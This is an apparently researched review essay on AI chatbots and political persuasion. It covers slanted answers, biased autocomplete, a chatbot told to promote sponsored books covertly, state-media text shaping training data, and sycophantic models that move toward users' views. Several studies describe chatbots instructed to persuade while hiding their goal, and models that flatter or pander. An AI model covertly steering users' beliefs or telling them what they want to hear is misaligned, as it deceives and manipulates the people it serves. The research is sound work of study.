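One view is that daily reliance gives AI companies, and any government that controls them, an audience no broadcaster has had. Coughlin's 30 million listeners heard him once a week, while about a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day. Chatbot users also pay attention, because they have just asked a question and want the answer. Free Systems argues that even if politics is a small share of chatbot use, its effect need not be small. Its author once advised Facebook, whose executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6 percent of what users saw, but many people still thought the platform could shape elections.

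In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, the political scientists Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez expect much less change. They think AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns, so people who follow politics will use it to follow politics and the rest will use it for other things. Prior found that cable television had already divided news fans from entertainment fans in this way. Nyhan and his colleagues think AI will have more important effects elsewhere, for example by making it easier for governments and groups with few resources to monitor people and produce content.

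So far the evidence on deliberate use mostly supports Nyhan and colleagues. People who go to chatbots for news disproportionately follow the news already. According to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), the share of Americans who say they never use AI to learn about politics was 53 percent in September 2025 and 56 percent in April 2026, so there is no sign that the audience grew.

The case that AI enlarges the audience for propaganda is stronger when people are not looking for politics. A search summary, a work assignment or a conversation with a chatbot can bring political content to someone who would never open a news site. Wojcieszak and colleagues found that ordinary websites already do this, and AI may do the same. Young adults are an important test because they use chatbots the most. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 17 percent of the youngest group used them for news,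 compared with 5 percent of the oldest.

AI could also take over an existing audience without enlarging it. Britain's AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used an ordinary search engine. If the same people are now asking chatbots the same questions, Nyhan and colleagues are right that exposure has not changed. But a chatbot gives one answer where a search engine used to offer links to many publishers, so whoever controls that answer gains influence over people who were already interested in politics.

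Surveys that followed the same people for several years could help settle whether AI brings politics to people whom broadcasters and newspapers have lost. It would have done so if people who ignored the news in 2024 were reading its political answers every week by 2028. If political conversations with AI still came mainly from committed news readers, and their share of all conversations fell back to its usual level after each election, Nyhan and colleagues' prediction would look correct. Researchers would also need to examine answers to questions about jobs, health and money, because a count of political questions misses any politics in those answers.

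## Whether slant inside requested help changes views

A tenant who asks a chatbot about rents may get political content in the answer without looking for it. This helps a propagandist only if the answer is slanted and shifts the tenant's views in the same direction.

Slant might work better inside requested help than in a party broadcast. Venezuelans who heard Chávez knew who was speaking, and those who disliked him could turn him off or discount what he said. People choose a chatbot because it is good at explaining things or summarising documents, so they have little reason to ask which side it favours. Someone who wants help with a benefits form is probably not on guard against persuasion. Even in political conversations with AI, 89.5 percent of users' messages ask for information, writing or help with documents, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

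Most users seem to trust chatbots' answers. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed British adults just after the 2024 election. Among those who had used chatbots for political information, 87 percent called them accurate and 62 percent thought them politically neutral, while the other 38 percent saw some bias.

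A slanted answer can be entirely accurate. Suppose ten established facts bear on a proposal to cap rents, five for it and five against. If an answer gives four of the favourable facts and one unfavourable one, a tenant who checks every sentence will find it true. The tenant would have to know the four unfavourable facts it left out to notice the slant. As in Zaller's model, the people who know least should therefore be the easiest to influence.

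Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, measured this kind of lean in 18 language models that are now out of date. The models refused to answer questions about the drawbacks of Joe Biden's policies 35.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.9 percent for Donald Trump's. They also wrote an average of 170 words about the benefits of Biden's policies and 147 about those of Trump's.

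AI can also remove slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries that three AI browsers made of articles from 15 news outlets. The summaries toned down the articles' partisan and emotional content, and the articles supported about 83 percent of the summaries' sentences. A reader of a partisan newspaper might get less slant from the summary than from the article. But a model has less freedom when it summarises a given article than when it selects the facts for an answer itself.

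### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

Early evidence suggested that a model's ordinary political lean could change voters' views. In 2024, Potter and colleagues recruited 935 registered American voters and had 695 of them discuss Biden's and Trump's policies with a chatbot for five exchanges. The researchers did not tell the chatbots to persuade anyone, but Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, and nearly a fifth of Trump's supporters became less supportive of him. Potter and colleagues did not establish which feature of the conversations caused the shift.

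People may change their minds just from spending time on a subject. In their main experiment, Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 people in Britain to research two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID policy), using either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. The chatbot group took about 18 minutes and the search group about 20.

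Both the chatbot group and the search group also moved towards progressive views on the subjects they had researched, again by about the same amount. Without the search group for comparison, readers could have attributed the shift to the chatbot, even though ordinary research produced a similar one. A similar effect may explain part of the change among the voters who discussed Biden and Trump.

In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told one version of the chatbot to argue for a side and another to agree with whatever the user already thought. Neither changed beliefs more than the standard version. But the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average. Luettgau and colleagues also caution that they did not test models known for a strong political bias, which might have had more effect.

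Chatbots may sometimes inform voters better than the alternatives. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide to California's November 2024 referendums. Voters who used it answered in-depth questions better than those who used an ordinary digital guide, and were less overconfident about what they knew.

Later studies disagree about whether ordinary conversations with a chatbot shift people's political views. Hackenburg and colleagues write that conversations with general-purpose chatbots can do so, but they cite other research and did not test this themselves. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, ran a randomised experiment in which American voters discussed a policy with a model. On average, people moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, but this came entirely from conversations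 in which the model had been told to argue for one side. When the model behaved normally, the researchers found no effect, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had said in advance would matter.

A model's ordinary lean may also vary by issue. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters, and found that many looked moderate overall only because their strongly liberal and strongly conservative positions on different subjects offset each other. A party would gain little from a chatbot that helped it on some issues but hurt it on others.

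*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) did find a very small effect when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was not instructed to persuade. In the study, 1,912 Americans read factually accurate summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, either taken from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4o. They then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Those who read Wikipedia's summaries averaged 3.47, and those who read GPT-4o's averaged 3.57.

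That tenth of a point was statistically significant for the whole sample, but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. It is also a difference between two texts, and Wikipedia's is not necessarily neutral. The finding may be compatible with Aldahoul and colleagues' result, because few people would have had opinions about a strike in 1919, while many would have had them about a current policy. A model's ordinary lean probably has close to no effect on views about familiar issues and a slightly larger effect on views about obscure ones.

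### Answers with a deliberate slant

Researchers have found clearer effects when they chose the slant themselves. In one of the earliest such experiments, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a chatbot before giving an opinion (GeekWire, *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*). The researchers chose unfamiliar topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, because few people would have firm views about them. They secretly added an instruction to every message, such as to answer as a radical left-wing Democrat (PsyPost, *Just a few chats with a biased AI*). The biased chatbots shifted opinions, often by changing how they framed the topic (UW News, *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views*, 2025).

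Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write slanted versions of their historical summaries without changing the facts. On a five-point scale where higher scores are more liberal, the average opinion was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia's version and 3.67 after reading the liberal one, which raised scores among readers of every political leaning. The conservative version lowered the average to 3.36, mainly because conservatives became more conservative. Both shifts are small, but the liberal version had twice the effect of GPT-4o's normal summary.

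The effect seems to be larger in conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues found that a model told to argue for one side moved people more than 10 points further than the same model behaving normally. People moved less when the model argued against their own party, so they still resisted somewhat. Those who followed the news closely were no more resistant than others.

Search summaries are a more realistic test of how AI affects people who never meant to consult it. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation search pages about four disputed health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. The table gives the change relative to a page without a summary, in standard deviations.

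| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

A summary could therefore change what people thought of a product or practice without changing what they wanted the government to do about it. Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic and on those who trusted AI in general. Placing a summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

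Xu and colleagues chose the topics and showed participants the pages. People searching for an answer to their own health question may read more carefully because the answer matters to them, or may skip the summary and open a link. The experiment shows that a slanted summary can influence people who see it, but it is weaker evidence of how much influence the summary would have in everyday searches.

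### Suggestions that appear while people write

A writing assistant can put a political argument into text that the user thinks of as their own. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, first tested this with GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

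A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, confirmed the result with newer models and more political questions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. As some of them typed, an AI assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help.

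About three in ten people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, yet their views also differed from those of the unaided group. The assistant changed opinions more than a list of the same arguments did when another group read it before writing. So the effect did not come only from the information in the suggestions, though the experiments could not identify the psychological process responsible. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, or the assistant's arguments may have been easier to remember.

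In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant again moved towards its position, and the comparison group did not. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

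*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation that would apply to slant by omission. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant chose which ideas they saw. Someone with mixed feelings about the death penalty can agree with every suggestion and still write a one-sided essay if the assistant never offers arguments for the other side. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, and its assistant, like the others, was deliberately slanted.

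Telling people about the slant did not reduce its effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, and both groups' views shifted as much as those of people who were not told. This counts against the idea that slant works only because people fail to notice it. Warnings may be more useful in an open argument, where people can look for flaws in the other side's case instead of just trying to finish a sentence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning gave people some protection when they then talked with a model that tried to change their minds.

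The slant can also affect people who never used the assistant. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI. The paragraphs written with AI made readers think the writers held stronger opinions. Many writers objected to how the AI had misrepresented them but still preferred its version. Other readers found the AI-assisted text more persuasive when it misrepresented the writer more. An assistant with a consistent political lean could therefore spread that lean through emails and posts that appear to come from friends and colleagues.

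It is still unclear how long these changes last. Shu and colleagues asked for opinions right after people read the summaries, and Dolan notes that the autocomplete experiments measured only short-term effects. Even the openly persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed lost most of their effect within a year. Someone who uses the same assistant every day might keep encountering the same slant, but the experiments did not test whether repeated small effects add up.

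### A chatbot that sold books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) directly compares advertising through a chatbot with advertising through a search engine. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

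Some participants used a search engine that moved sponsored books up the results. Others talked to one of five leading AI models, which either listed the sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or actively promoted them. Twenty people in 100 would have picked a sponsored book anyway, so the third column of the table gives the share of the other 80 who picked one. The last column scores how accurately people identified the promoted books, with a zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

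| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Other choices redirected | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, higher placement | 22.4% | 3% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, higher placement only | 26.8% | 9% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 52% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 44% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 26% | 9.5% |

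A chatbot that hid its purpose sold sponsored books almost twice as often as the search engine, 40.7 percent of the time versus 22.4 percent. Very little of that difference came from the chat format. When the chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, it sold them 4.4 percentage points more often than search, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The rest came from what the chatbot said about the books, which a list of search results could not include.

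Hiding its purpose also made the chatbot less persuasive. It sold far fewer sponsored books than when it promoted them freely, but only 14.6 percent of people noticed any bias, compared with 22.3 percent when it did not hide its purpose. A propagandist would face the same trade-off between persuading people and avoiding detection. As with the writing assistant, a warning made little difference. The labels and the notice that the chatbot would promote some books reduced its success by less than 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

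The low rate of detection is the finding most likely to carry over to politics. Someone who wants a good thriller or a quick explanation of a ballot measure is thinking about the task and has no alternatives to compare with the chatbot's answer. A voter who asks about six unfamiliar candidates for county judge is in much the same position as the book buyers.

People already care about most political choices, whereas the book buyers had weak preferences. When offered a dollar in exchange for the book they had chosen, between 61 and 70 percent accepted. Many voters would not support the other party for any amount of money. If only 10 in every 100 voters were as open to suggestion as the book buyers, and all 10 consulted a chatbot that redirected 26 percent of them, fewer than 3 votes per 100 would change.

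The book buyers also chose immediately, in the shop that was trying to influence them, whereas voters choose days or weeks later, after hearing from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns. A purchase also doesn't show whether a belief has changed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on political attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A chatbot's rate of book sales therefore does not reliably predict how far it could change opinions about immigration, or whether people whose opinions changed would vote.

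### Owners, advertisers and state media

A chatbot's owner can introduce slant most directly by changing its instructions. Shu and colleagues note that xAI's chatbot Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts after the company changed its instructions to allow "politically incorrect" claims. Google stopped its Gemini model from making pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. People noticed these cases because the results were bizarre, but an instruction to mention a tax cut's benefits before its costs would be much harder to spot.

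Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of what a determined owner could achieve, because an owner could give the same instruction to argue for one side. But the instruction was to argue openly, and the book experiment suggests that a concealed version would have less effect.

Salvi and colleagues point out that AI models are expensive to run and that companies which once called advertising in chatbots a last resort are now trying it. Most advertisers want to sell products and have no interest in which party wins. The risk to politics would come from campaigns that paid for favourable treatment, or businesses that paid for favourable answers about a law affecting them. The book experiment shows that paid promotion can work, but not that anyone has bought political answers.

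State media can influence a model without its owner's help or knowledge. Companies train models on enormous amounts of internet text, and governments publish online for free while many independent newspapers charge readers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched an open collection of Chinese web text, of the kind used for training, for wording from government-scripted newspaper articles and from articles on the state study app Xuexi Qiangguo.

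About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the collection. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, which means much of the wording had spread elsewhere on the internet.

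Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by giving a small open model extra training on scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese web text had a weaker effect, so the change did not come simply from training on more Chinese.

They could not repeat this with commercial models, whose training data is secret, so they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose it about half the time. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, models' answers in the local language also tended to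 be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the study, repeated the tests on newer models in 2026 and found the same pattern.

Much earlier propaganda failed because few people paid attention to it, but a model can learn from an article that hardly anyone read. Officials who used software to collect their points on Xuexi Qiangguo ignored its articles, yet those articles can still shape a chatbot's answers to other people. Waight and colleagues describe this as laundering, because the reader gets the government's version without being told it came from the government. Someone who distrusts a state newspaper therefore doesn't have the same reason to distrust the chatbot.

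These studies measured the models' answers but not what users believed after reading them. The slant was usually closer to the ordinary lean that Aldahoul and colleagues found had no detectable effect than to an open argument. It was strongest in the language of the country whose government controls the press. A person in China who asks in Chinese might otherwise have read a state newspaper, so the government gains more from a slanted answer when the person asking lives abroad and would otherwise have read an independent Chinese-language newspaper.

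## How AI users still select, ignore and leave

Chatbot users can still avoid a slanted message. They choose which model to open, they can stop reading, and they can leave if they notice a slant, much as earlier audiences chose newspapers and switched off speeches. Unlike radio listeners, they can also influence what they hear by how they word the question.

### Choosing a model

When a chatbot's politics are easy to see, people tend to choose one that shares their own. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 293 Americans could choose between two chatbots for checking news headlines. One used left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other used right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Participants saw these names before choosing. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4 percent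 of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

A similar divide exists on the social network X, where users can ask either Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity, to check a post. *@Grok Is This True?* covers almost 1.7 million of these requests from 2025. The people asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. In a related experiment with 1,592 Americans, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew which model had written them, but they did not differ in this way over Perplexity's.

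Most people choose a chatbot for reasons other than politics, and the most popular one has users in both parties. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 44 percent of American adults have used ChatGPT and only 8 percent have used Grok. EMI Research Solutions' market-research survey, *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, found that 56 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT. A slant in ChatGPT would therefore reach both parties about equally.

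That could change, because trust in AI companies is becoming more partisan. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. But researchers have more often found that OpenAI's models lean left, so the slant of their answers probably doesn't explain Republicans' greater trust in the company.

### Leading questions

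People's existing views affect what they ask, usually unintentionally. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, then write a search term to find out more. People tended to search for benefits if they thought it was probably healthy and for risks if they thought it was harmful. Only 8 percent said they had wanted to confirm what they believed.

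The wording of a prompt affects what people conclude. In another of their experiments, 774 people read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite prompts, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Although the answers acknowledged the other side, the two groups' opinions on nuclear energy, gas prices and crime differed by about half a standard deviation.

Leading questions have less effect when people write their own questions, because most of those are fairly neutral. Between 9 and 34 percent of people's search terms favoured one side, depending on the topic. Leung and Urminsky also had some people search for the "benefits and risks" of caffeine while others used their own words. The balanced search weakened the link between people's earlier and later beliefs by only about a seventh.

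A chatbot question can reveal more about a person's politics than a few search terms. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put questions on ten political topics to ten models, changing only the politically loaded words, so one version might say "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants". On a five-point scale from one political side to the other, the answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points. The gap was 1.14 points when the questions contained a political assumption, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow.

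Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of paired questions for the seven models that anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for the three commercial ones. Telling a model that the user was liberal rather than conservative moved its answers by 0.6 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. The users were invented, so the experiment did not test whether these changes affect anyone's opinions.

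An AI company can make a chatbot's answers depend less on how users word their questions. When Leung and Urminsky had a chatbot give several perspectives whatever the wording, people's beliefs changed and they found the answers just as useful. An owner might also be able to slant answers whatever the wording without annoying users, though the experiment did not test this.

### Models that agree with their users

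Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users. *AI Pandering* (2026) used software posing as users with different politics to talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccines. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

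Not every company's model behaves this way. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants from six developers with users who differed only in their stated politics. Claude refused to give most of these users its view. It engaged with conservatives more often but did not move towards their position.

An agreeable chatbot can strengthen the views people already hold. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and brief conversations with these chatbots made their views more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while flattery mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

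Those chatbots were unusually agreeable or disagreeable, so ordinary ones may have a different effect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report that standard models showed no effect on political attitudes in the same experiments. In their own experiment, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give away and whether to support a policy. Each person said which way they were leaning, then decided either after talking to a chatbot or without one.

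The standard chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. But among people who started on opposite sides, those who used the chatbot made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3 percent expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The most likely explanation for the result is that even a sycophantic answer contains arguments a person had not considered. A version told to be more agreeable brought choices together less, but did not drive them apart.

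A Financial Times analysis found something similar for political views. In the excerpt that The Living Library reprints, Grok nudges people towards the centre-right, and ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek towards the centre-left. All four move people away from the extremes, even when the chatbot knows a user's politics. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable". Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is stronger evidence because it had a comparison group, but few of its decisions were political.

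Sycophancy makes it harder for a propagandist to move everyone in the same direction. Suppose a policy's opponents are spread evenly between 0 and 50 on a 100-point scale of support. A slanted chatbot that raises everyone's support by 4 points would move 8 in 100 opponents past the midpoint. If the chatbot also moves people 3 points further towards the side they already favour, opponents gain only 1 point, and 2 in 100 cross the midpoint. Supporters gain 7 points, but they already supported the policy. The chatbot might make them more willing to march or donate, which would be more useful to a government that wanted to energise its followers than to one that needed converts.

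This obstacle is much smaller when people have no view for the chatbot to agree with. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested slant and flattery together on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. Slanted information strongly affected people's opinions of the system, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. People who had come across ranked-choice voting before were less affected by either. A chatbot's owner could therefore have it flatter users and slant its answers on an obscure subject without one undermining the other.

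### Skimming, checking and staying

People can also ignore political answers or not ask for them. In the Verasight survey, about 65 percent of Americans aged 65 and over said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, compared with 47 percent of those aged 30 to 49. Majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents were uncomfortable using a chatbot to choose a candidate.

There is little direct evidence on how much of an answer people read. NPR reported that Adam Johnson, the West Virginian who went through his ballot with ChatGPT, asked it to "touch on" immigration, got a detailed comparison of two candidates, and replied that he had only wanted to touch on it. Skimming may protect people from a slant near the end of a long answer, but not from one in the first sentence. The search summaries that Xu and colleagues tested likewise had more effect at the top of the page.

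Checking an answer elsewhere takes more effort, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research showing that people look for outside confirmation less often when they use AI, and that they fail to check results that fit their existing beliefs. Users therefore seem least likely to catch a slant towards their own side.

Some voters check one chatbot's answers against another's, as one told NPR he often does. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's influence on people at Johns Hopkins University, thinks this is better than asking the same model twice but has seen no evidence that it works. Comparing chatbots would at least reveal some disagreements. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6 percent of the X posts that both had checked.

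Even people who notice a slant may keep using the chatbot and believing it. He and colleagues also had 412 people use both of their fact-checking chatbots, and most could tell which way each one leaned. On a five-point scale, trust in a true headline rose by an average of 0.93 points when a chatbot called it true and fell by 0.96 when a chatbot called it false. A chatbot's politics made little difference to its influence. The exception was true headlines that favoured the other party, which people came to trust less if the chatbot confirming them also seemed politically distant.

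Trusting these chatbots was often reasonable, since they were right about 80 to 91 percent of the time and usually cited professional fact-checkers. But participants also trusted the chatbots' mistakes. They had to use both chatbots, so the experiment cannot show how many would have left the one they disagreed with.

Johnson noticed a different problem with ChatGPT, which he called "a people pleaser" that speaks well of whatever a user leans towards, but he kept using it to research his ballot. Some users may even stay because the model agrees with them. Cheng et al. (2026) found that talking through a personal conflict with a sycophantic model made people want to use it again. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that making a standard chatbot more sycophantic had the opposite effect, so today's models may already be about as agreeable as most people want.

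### Telling people what a chatbot is for

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether telling people protects them from persuasion. In late July, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation, and a third saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions. Those instructions named the position the chatbot would argue for and told it to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide its goal.

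Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw only the AI label. It rose by 6.3 points, half as much as with no label, among those who also saw the instructions and so knew the chatbot's purpose.

The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98 percent in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and nearly three in ten of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. Showing people the instructions worked by making them less willing to accept what the chatbot said, not less attentive. They wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, but argued back more in their own minds and found the conversation more manipulative.

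Earlier warnings had little effect on people using slanted writing assistants or buying books from a chatbot. This card may have worked better because it named the side the chatbot would take, and because people were openly arguing with the chatbot and could look for weaknesses. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the whole card at once, so they cannot tell which part mattered. They also chose policies on which AI had already proved persuasive, and required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages. Outside an experiment, some people who read the card would presumably never start the conversation.

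The defence depends on the sender telling the truth. A campaign that follows the law might disclose its instructions, but a government using a chatbot for covert propaganda would not. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit.

### How people react to AI outreach

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, the same two researchers studied how people judge a campaign that uses AI, whether or not it persuades them. They surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain in early 2026. Each person named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that was contacting people. The descriptions differed in whether a human or a chatbot would talk to people, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

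The table shows the average differences on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Judgement | AI instead of a human, US | AI instead of a human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23* |
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58* | −0.55* | −0.50* | −0.57* |
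| Threat to personal freedom | +0.19* | +0.27* | +0.87* | +0.79* |
| Positive impact | −0.44* | −0.31* | −0.30* | −0.31* |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38* | +0.50* | +0.42* | +0.56* |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55* | +0.48* | +0.38* | +0.40* |

People disliked the use of AI about as much as an open attempt to persuade them. Each lowered acceptability by roughly 0.4 standard deviations in both countries. But they objected to AI because it seemed an inappropriate way for a campaign to behave, while the attempt to persuade felt much more like a threat to their freedom.

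This disapproval did not make people less willing to talk to a chatbot than to a human campaigner. In Britain, the more people usually avoided political conversations, the more a chatbot appealed to them relative to a human. That fits Jessica Alter's suggestion that chatbots might reach some voters canvassers cannot. But the survey measured reactions to a description, and few people answer real campaign texts, regardless of what they say about them.

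A campaign may suffer later if people avoid its next message or think less of the organisation behind it. A sender who covertly used an ordinary chatbot would avoid both effects, because users start those conversations themselves and see no campaign to blame.

### When leaving does not help

People cannot avoid a slant they do not notice, and they judge chatbots' bias poorly. Participants in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* thought the chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased and the ones that challenged them were highly biased. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants in Cheng et al.'s study rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective. A chatbot owner's slant is therefore more likely to put off opponents than supporters, as Chávez's speeches did, unless it is too subtle for either group to notice.

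People who notice a slant may still decide that leaving isn't worth the trouble. By the earlier calculation, an answer with one chance in ten of leading a voter to the wrong party costs her about one-twentieth of a cent. If she needed two hours to move her notes and projects to another chatbot and valued her time at $10 an hour, leaving would cost her $20, the same as 40,000 such answers. She would probably leave only if the slant annoyed her or she objected to it on principle.

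She could instead keep the chatbot for work and ask about politics elsewhere. *Personality over Precision* (2025) found that the people who used ChatGPT every day also used Google every day, so many users already have an alternative. Asking elsewhere would not help her avoid political content that appears inside a work task.

Leaving an AI companion means losing a relationship, and other people may not seem like a good substitute. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares agreeable chatbots with neutral ones and reports that the agreeable ones changed how people felt about human company over time. Someone who finds human company less satisfying might tolerate political remarks from an AI companion, even if the same remarks would make them close a news site.

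Switching chatbots also fails if the alternatives lean the same way. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six widely used chatbots on the parties and issues in Sweden's 2026 election. Their answers tended towards the position of the Social Democrats, the largest party. The exception was Grok, whose answers were equally close to the Social Democrats and to the Moderates, the prime minister's right-wing party. In a similar American test, every model leaned towards the Democrats.

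Models can share a slant without any agreement between their owners. For example, the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues traced could affect every model trained on the same web pages. A user who switches between such models still gets the same slant, much as Venezuelan viewers without cable found the same speech on every channel.

The chatbots may be less alike in ordinary use than in these tests. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked six models to describe who was probably asking them a set of survey questions. In 94 percent of the descriptions, the person was a researcher, a pollster or someone similar, and the models treated left-leaning answers as what such a person expected. A conservative voter might get different answers. The Swedish study also found that chatbots generally followed instructions to write for or against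 a party, so a user who suspected a lean could ask the same chatbot for the other side's case.
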